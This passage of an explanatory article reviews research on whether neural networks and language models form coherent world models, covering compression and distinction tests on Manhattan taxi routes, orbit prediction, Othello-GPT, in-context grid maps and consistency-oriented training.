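|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| ride, wait | 1 | Yes | No |
| wait, ride | 1 | Yes | No |
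| ride, ride | 0 | No | No |

The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, such as "ride, wait" and "wait, ride". A network that has learned only that people rarely ride two days in a row will fail, because it will allow "ride" after "ride, wait" but not after "wait, ride".

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, such as "wait" and "ride, wait". Both allow "ride" next, and only the sequence "ride, ride" separates them. A network that always allows both moves treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test but fails the distinction test.

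Vafa and colleagues score the distinction test on recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations valid after one history but not the other that the network also allows after only that history. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. In the compression test, both histories lead to the same state, so a pair scores 1 if the network treats them alike and 0 if it makes any distinction.

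### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a real street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, using records of taxi rides. They trained three networks on texts that each gave a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or north-west. The networks never received the map. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third from random walks.

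All three networks gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every next turn was legal. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the activations, as the table shows.

The last three columns come from a test with detours. At each move, with the probability shown, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, then checked whether the network still produced a valid route to the destination.

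| Trained on | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% | Valid with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of such routes would include at least one. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one, although the probe had suggested that the network kept track of its location.

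The distinction scores are a partly unfair test of the networks trained on shortest routes. A network that predicted those routes perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so it would score badly on recall even if it had a perfect map. But this does not explain the compression scores. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination is the same however the taxi reached the intersection, yet these networks usually treated two taxis with the same intersection and destination differently if they had arrived by different routes.

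The compression test is also strict. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%, so a move at 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another would count as a contradiction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a method without them. The detour results do not depend on the threshold and are the stronger evidence that two of the three networks lacked a usable map.

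Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. The map for the network trained on random walks included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the impossible streets.

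However, this map came from the network that handled detours best. It depicts the routes that the network generated, and the network may not contain any single map that matches it. What the network had learned about Manhattan was inconsistent, but good enough for it to recover from wrong turns.

The networks probably differ largely because of what their training routes covered. Random walks include streets that a sensible driver would avoid, so the network learns how to continue from almost anywhere. The random-walk network also had far more training data than the others. Size does not explain its advantage over the network trained on altered lengths, because the two were the same size.

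The same study tested chatbots with puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the seating. But when different clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were acceptable. It scored only 0.21 for compression, which measures this consistency. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

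### Planetary orbits and the force of gravity

A network might also have a coherent model of its training task but not use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn Newton's laws. Those laws explain Kepler's ellipses and also apply to problems unrelated to orbits.

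They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to give the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law has the strength

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used Newton's laws should need few examples to learn this. But with 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor.

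The researchers next gave it force data from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which distance does not appear. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law.

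That comparison favored the other model. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a sun, so its positions reveal very little about its mass, yet the force is proportional to that mass. The network had only positions, so it could hardly have got the masses right. It could still have learned that the force weakens with distance, but three of the five formulas leave distance out.

Another defence of the network is that it might have had a good model of ellipses, which would be enough to predict orbits without forces, as Kepler did. A broader test makes this less likely. The researchers adapted the network to 100 simple quantities calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. The masses are a problem in this test too, but a model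 of ellipses should have helped with the positions and velocities.

The orbit experiment is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning a model that transfers. But that network was small and trained only on coordinates. A chatbot is trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, so it can learn the law without discovering it from orbits.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

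When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board, its moves changed to fit, so it seemed to be a clear case of a network that used its world model. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues ran the automaton tests for compression and distinction on two versions of it. The version trained on random legal games did well on both tests, and it played almost perfectly after researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately after forced moves. As in Manhattan, the network trained on random moves had the more coherent model.

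Yet many separate rules can together produce a coherent result. According to Vafa and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others found that the computations inside an Othello network amounted to a "bag of heuristics", or local rules, rather than a coherent world model. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, the opponent had a disc on B4 and the player has one on C4, then B4 now belongs to the player. This rule would not cover the same pattern one row down, so the network would need another rule for that.

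Enough local rules may, however, amount to a board model, and in Othello the number needed can be counted. Every legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs, and the squares at its two ends define the line. The standard 8-by-8 board has 960 possible lines, leaving out moves to the four centre squares. A network with a correct rule for each line could find every legal move in every position and use the same rules to determine which discs to turn over.

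It is hard to say what such a network would lack on that board. On a 10-by-10 board, a player who understood the general rule could still apply it, but the 960 local rules would not cover the new squares. This is the difference between what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding and a collection of heuristics. A collection with gaps would also fail on the original board, but Othello-GPT chose illegal moves so rarely that any gaps must seldom have affected its choice.

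Gaps in a world model may matter more when the task changes. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained new networks on Othello and then adapted them to write out the board. The boards were often wrong in places but allowed the same next moves as the true board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had trained on. This fits their original training, which never rewarded them for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

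This finding seems to clash with the linear probes that read 99.6% of Othello-GPT's squares correctly. But a board has 64 squares, and if mistakes were independent, the chance of getting the whole board right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77.

A network can therefore represent nearly every square and still get many boards slightly wrong.

In another test, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few examples. They then checked whether a network gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71. Learning to play had not made the transformer more likely to base its answers on the board in a new task. Training did help some other designs, including Mamba, which rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Networks that did better on this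 kind of test also learned more easily to answer questions about the board, such as whether black or white had more discs.

### Layouts learned from a prompt

Chatbots often have to learn a layout from the user's input, without further training. Earlier research found that they form a kind of map when they do. If a model reads a long list of words in which each word is next to the previous one on a hidden grid, its activations for words that are neighbours on the grid gradually become more alike, until the activations match the grid's layout.

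*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B can use this map. The models were good at continuing the list with a neighbouring word when the list was part of their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, although their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

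In a harder task, examples of a rule followed the list. Each example might pair a word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on a 4-by-4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so they could apply the rule when the layout was written out. Lepori and colleagues call the internal map largely "inert", meaning it is present in the activations but does not help with the task.

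They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, all of which could reason in writing before answering. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When given the coordinates, the two Gemini models were nearly perfect.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that models can learn from demonstrations to use the map. They put up to 32 solved versions of the two-square task before the question. Each version had its own list of words, examples and answer, with the words in different places on the grid, so the model could not copy an answer from a demonstration but could learn what the list was for. Accuracy rose on all five layouts for all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely.

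Probes could read the layout from the activations equally well with and without demonstrations. But the demonstrations changed the direction in which the activations encoded the layout, so a probe trained with demonstrations failed on activations produced without them. The demonstrations also made the models rely more on the layout. The researchers tested this by erasing the layout from the activations and, as a control, erasing the same amount of unrelated information. The damage from erasing the layout, measured relative to the control, was greater with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

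Much of the gain in accuracy comes from ruling out words already shown in the prompt, which doesn't require a map of the grid. On a 4-by-4 grid, the two-square rule sorts the 16 words into eight pairs that share no words. The prompt shows six pairs and one word of a seventh, which leaves three possible answers. A model that learns from the examples never to repeat their words can therefore guess correctly a third of the time.

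To check this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the list of words in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so elimination explains most of their improvement. But three newer commercial models did clearly worse with shuffled lists. Elimination alone cannot explain how one of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations and unshuffled lists, even though it had to answer without written reasoning.

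The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Matsutani and colleagues start from the result of Lepori and colleagues, which they treat as the case with no demonstrations. Lepori and colleagues also tried repeating the task three times before the question, without success, but they kept every word in the same place each time and gave only three examples of the rule. The studies do conflict if "inert" describes a permanent limit of language models. The later results suggest that whether a model uses its map depends on the prompt and on the model. Still, a map that a model uses only after seeing other problems solved is much less useful than one it can use without such examples.

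### Training for consistency

Training a network to predict one token at a time does little to make it represent two histories similarly when they lead to the same state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to predict several future tokens at once. Its analysis suggests that this makes the representations of histories that share a future more similar, which is what the compression test checks for.

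It can also pull together too much. Suppose the training routes are A→C→E and B→D→E. A small model trained to predict two steps ahead learned that C and D both lead to E, and this strengthened the connection from A to D, although no training route went that way. Zhong and colleagues call such shortcuts structural hallucinations. To prevent them, they add two terms to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × consistency loss + 0.1 × anchoring loss.

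The network forecasts its own activations a few steps ahead. The consistency loss is the squared distance between that forecast and the network's actual activations at that point. The anchoring loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the network's stored representation of the token it is trying to predict. Both losses penalize a network that reaches the right answer through impossible intermediate steps.

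They tested this on networks that learned routes through maps with 100 places and measured how similar the activations were for different histories. The table compares ordinary training with their method, which predicts four tokens ahead.

| Map and pair of histories | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Random map, same goal and same next place | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Random map, same goal but different next place | 0.11 | 0.34 |
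| Street-like map, same goal and same next place | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Street-like map, same goal but different next place | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On the street-like map, the gap between the two kinds of pairs grew from 0.13 to 0.23, so the network merged matching histories and kept the others apart. On the random map, the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.12. The method made histories on that map more alike in general, which helps with compression but could make distinction harder. Zhong and colleagues report that their method made networks more robust to disturbances on the Manhattan taxi routes too.

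### How coherent people's mental maps are

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for deciding whether a language model has a world model, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. The automaton tests compare a network with the true map, which people would not match either. Many would guess that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west.

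People would also sometimes fail the compression test. A visitor who reaches a square once from the station and once from the river may not realize it is the same square, and may then give different directions from it. People cope with detours, but they can read street signs and recognize buildings, whereas the taxi networks had only a list of turns. A fairer comparison would be a passenger in a car with covered windows, who would probably soon lose track of where the car was.

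A resident who is wrong about one street can usually still get around the rest of the city, and will often correct the mistake after encountering it. This seems a more sensible standard than a map without errors. The network trained on shortest routes does not meet it, since a single unexpected turn usually kept it from reaching its destination. The network trained on random walks meets at least the first part, getting around despite errors. It reached its destination 74% of the time even when researchers replaced three out of four of its turns, although the streets on its map would be impossible to build.
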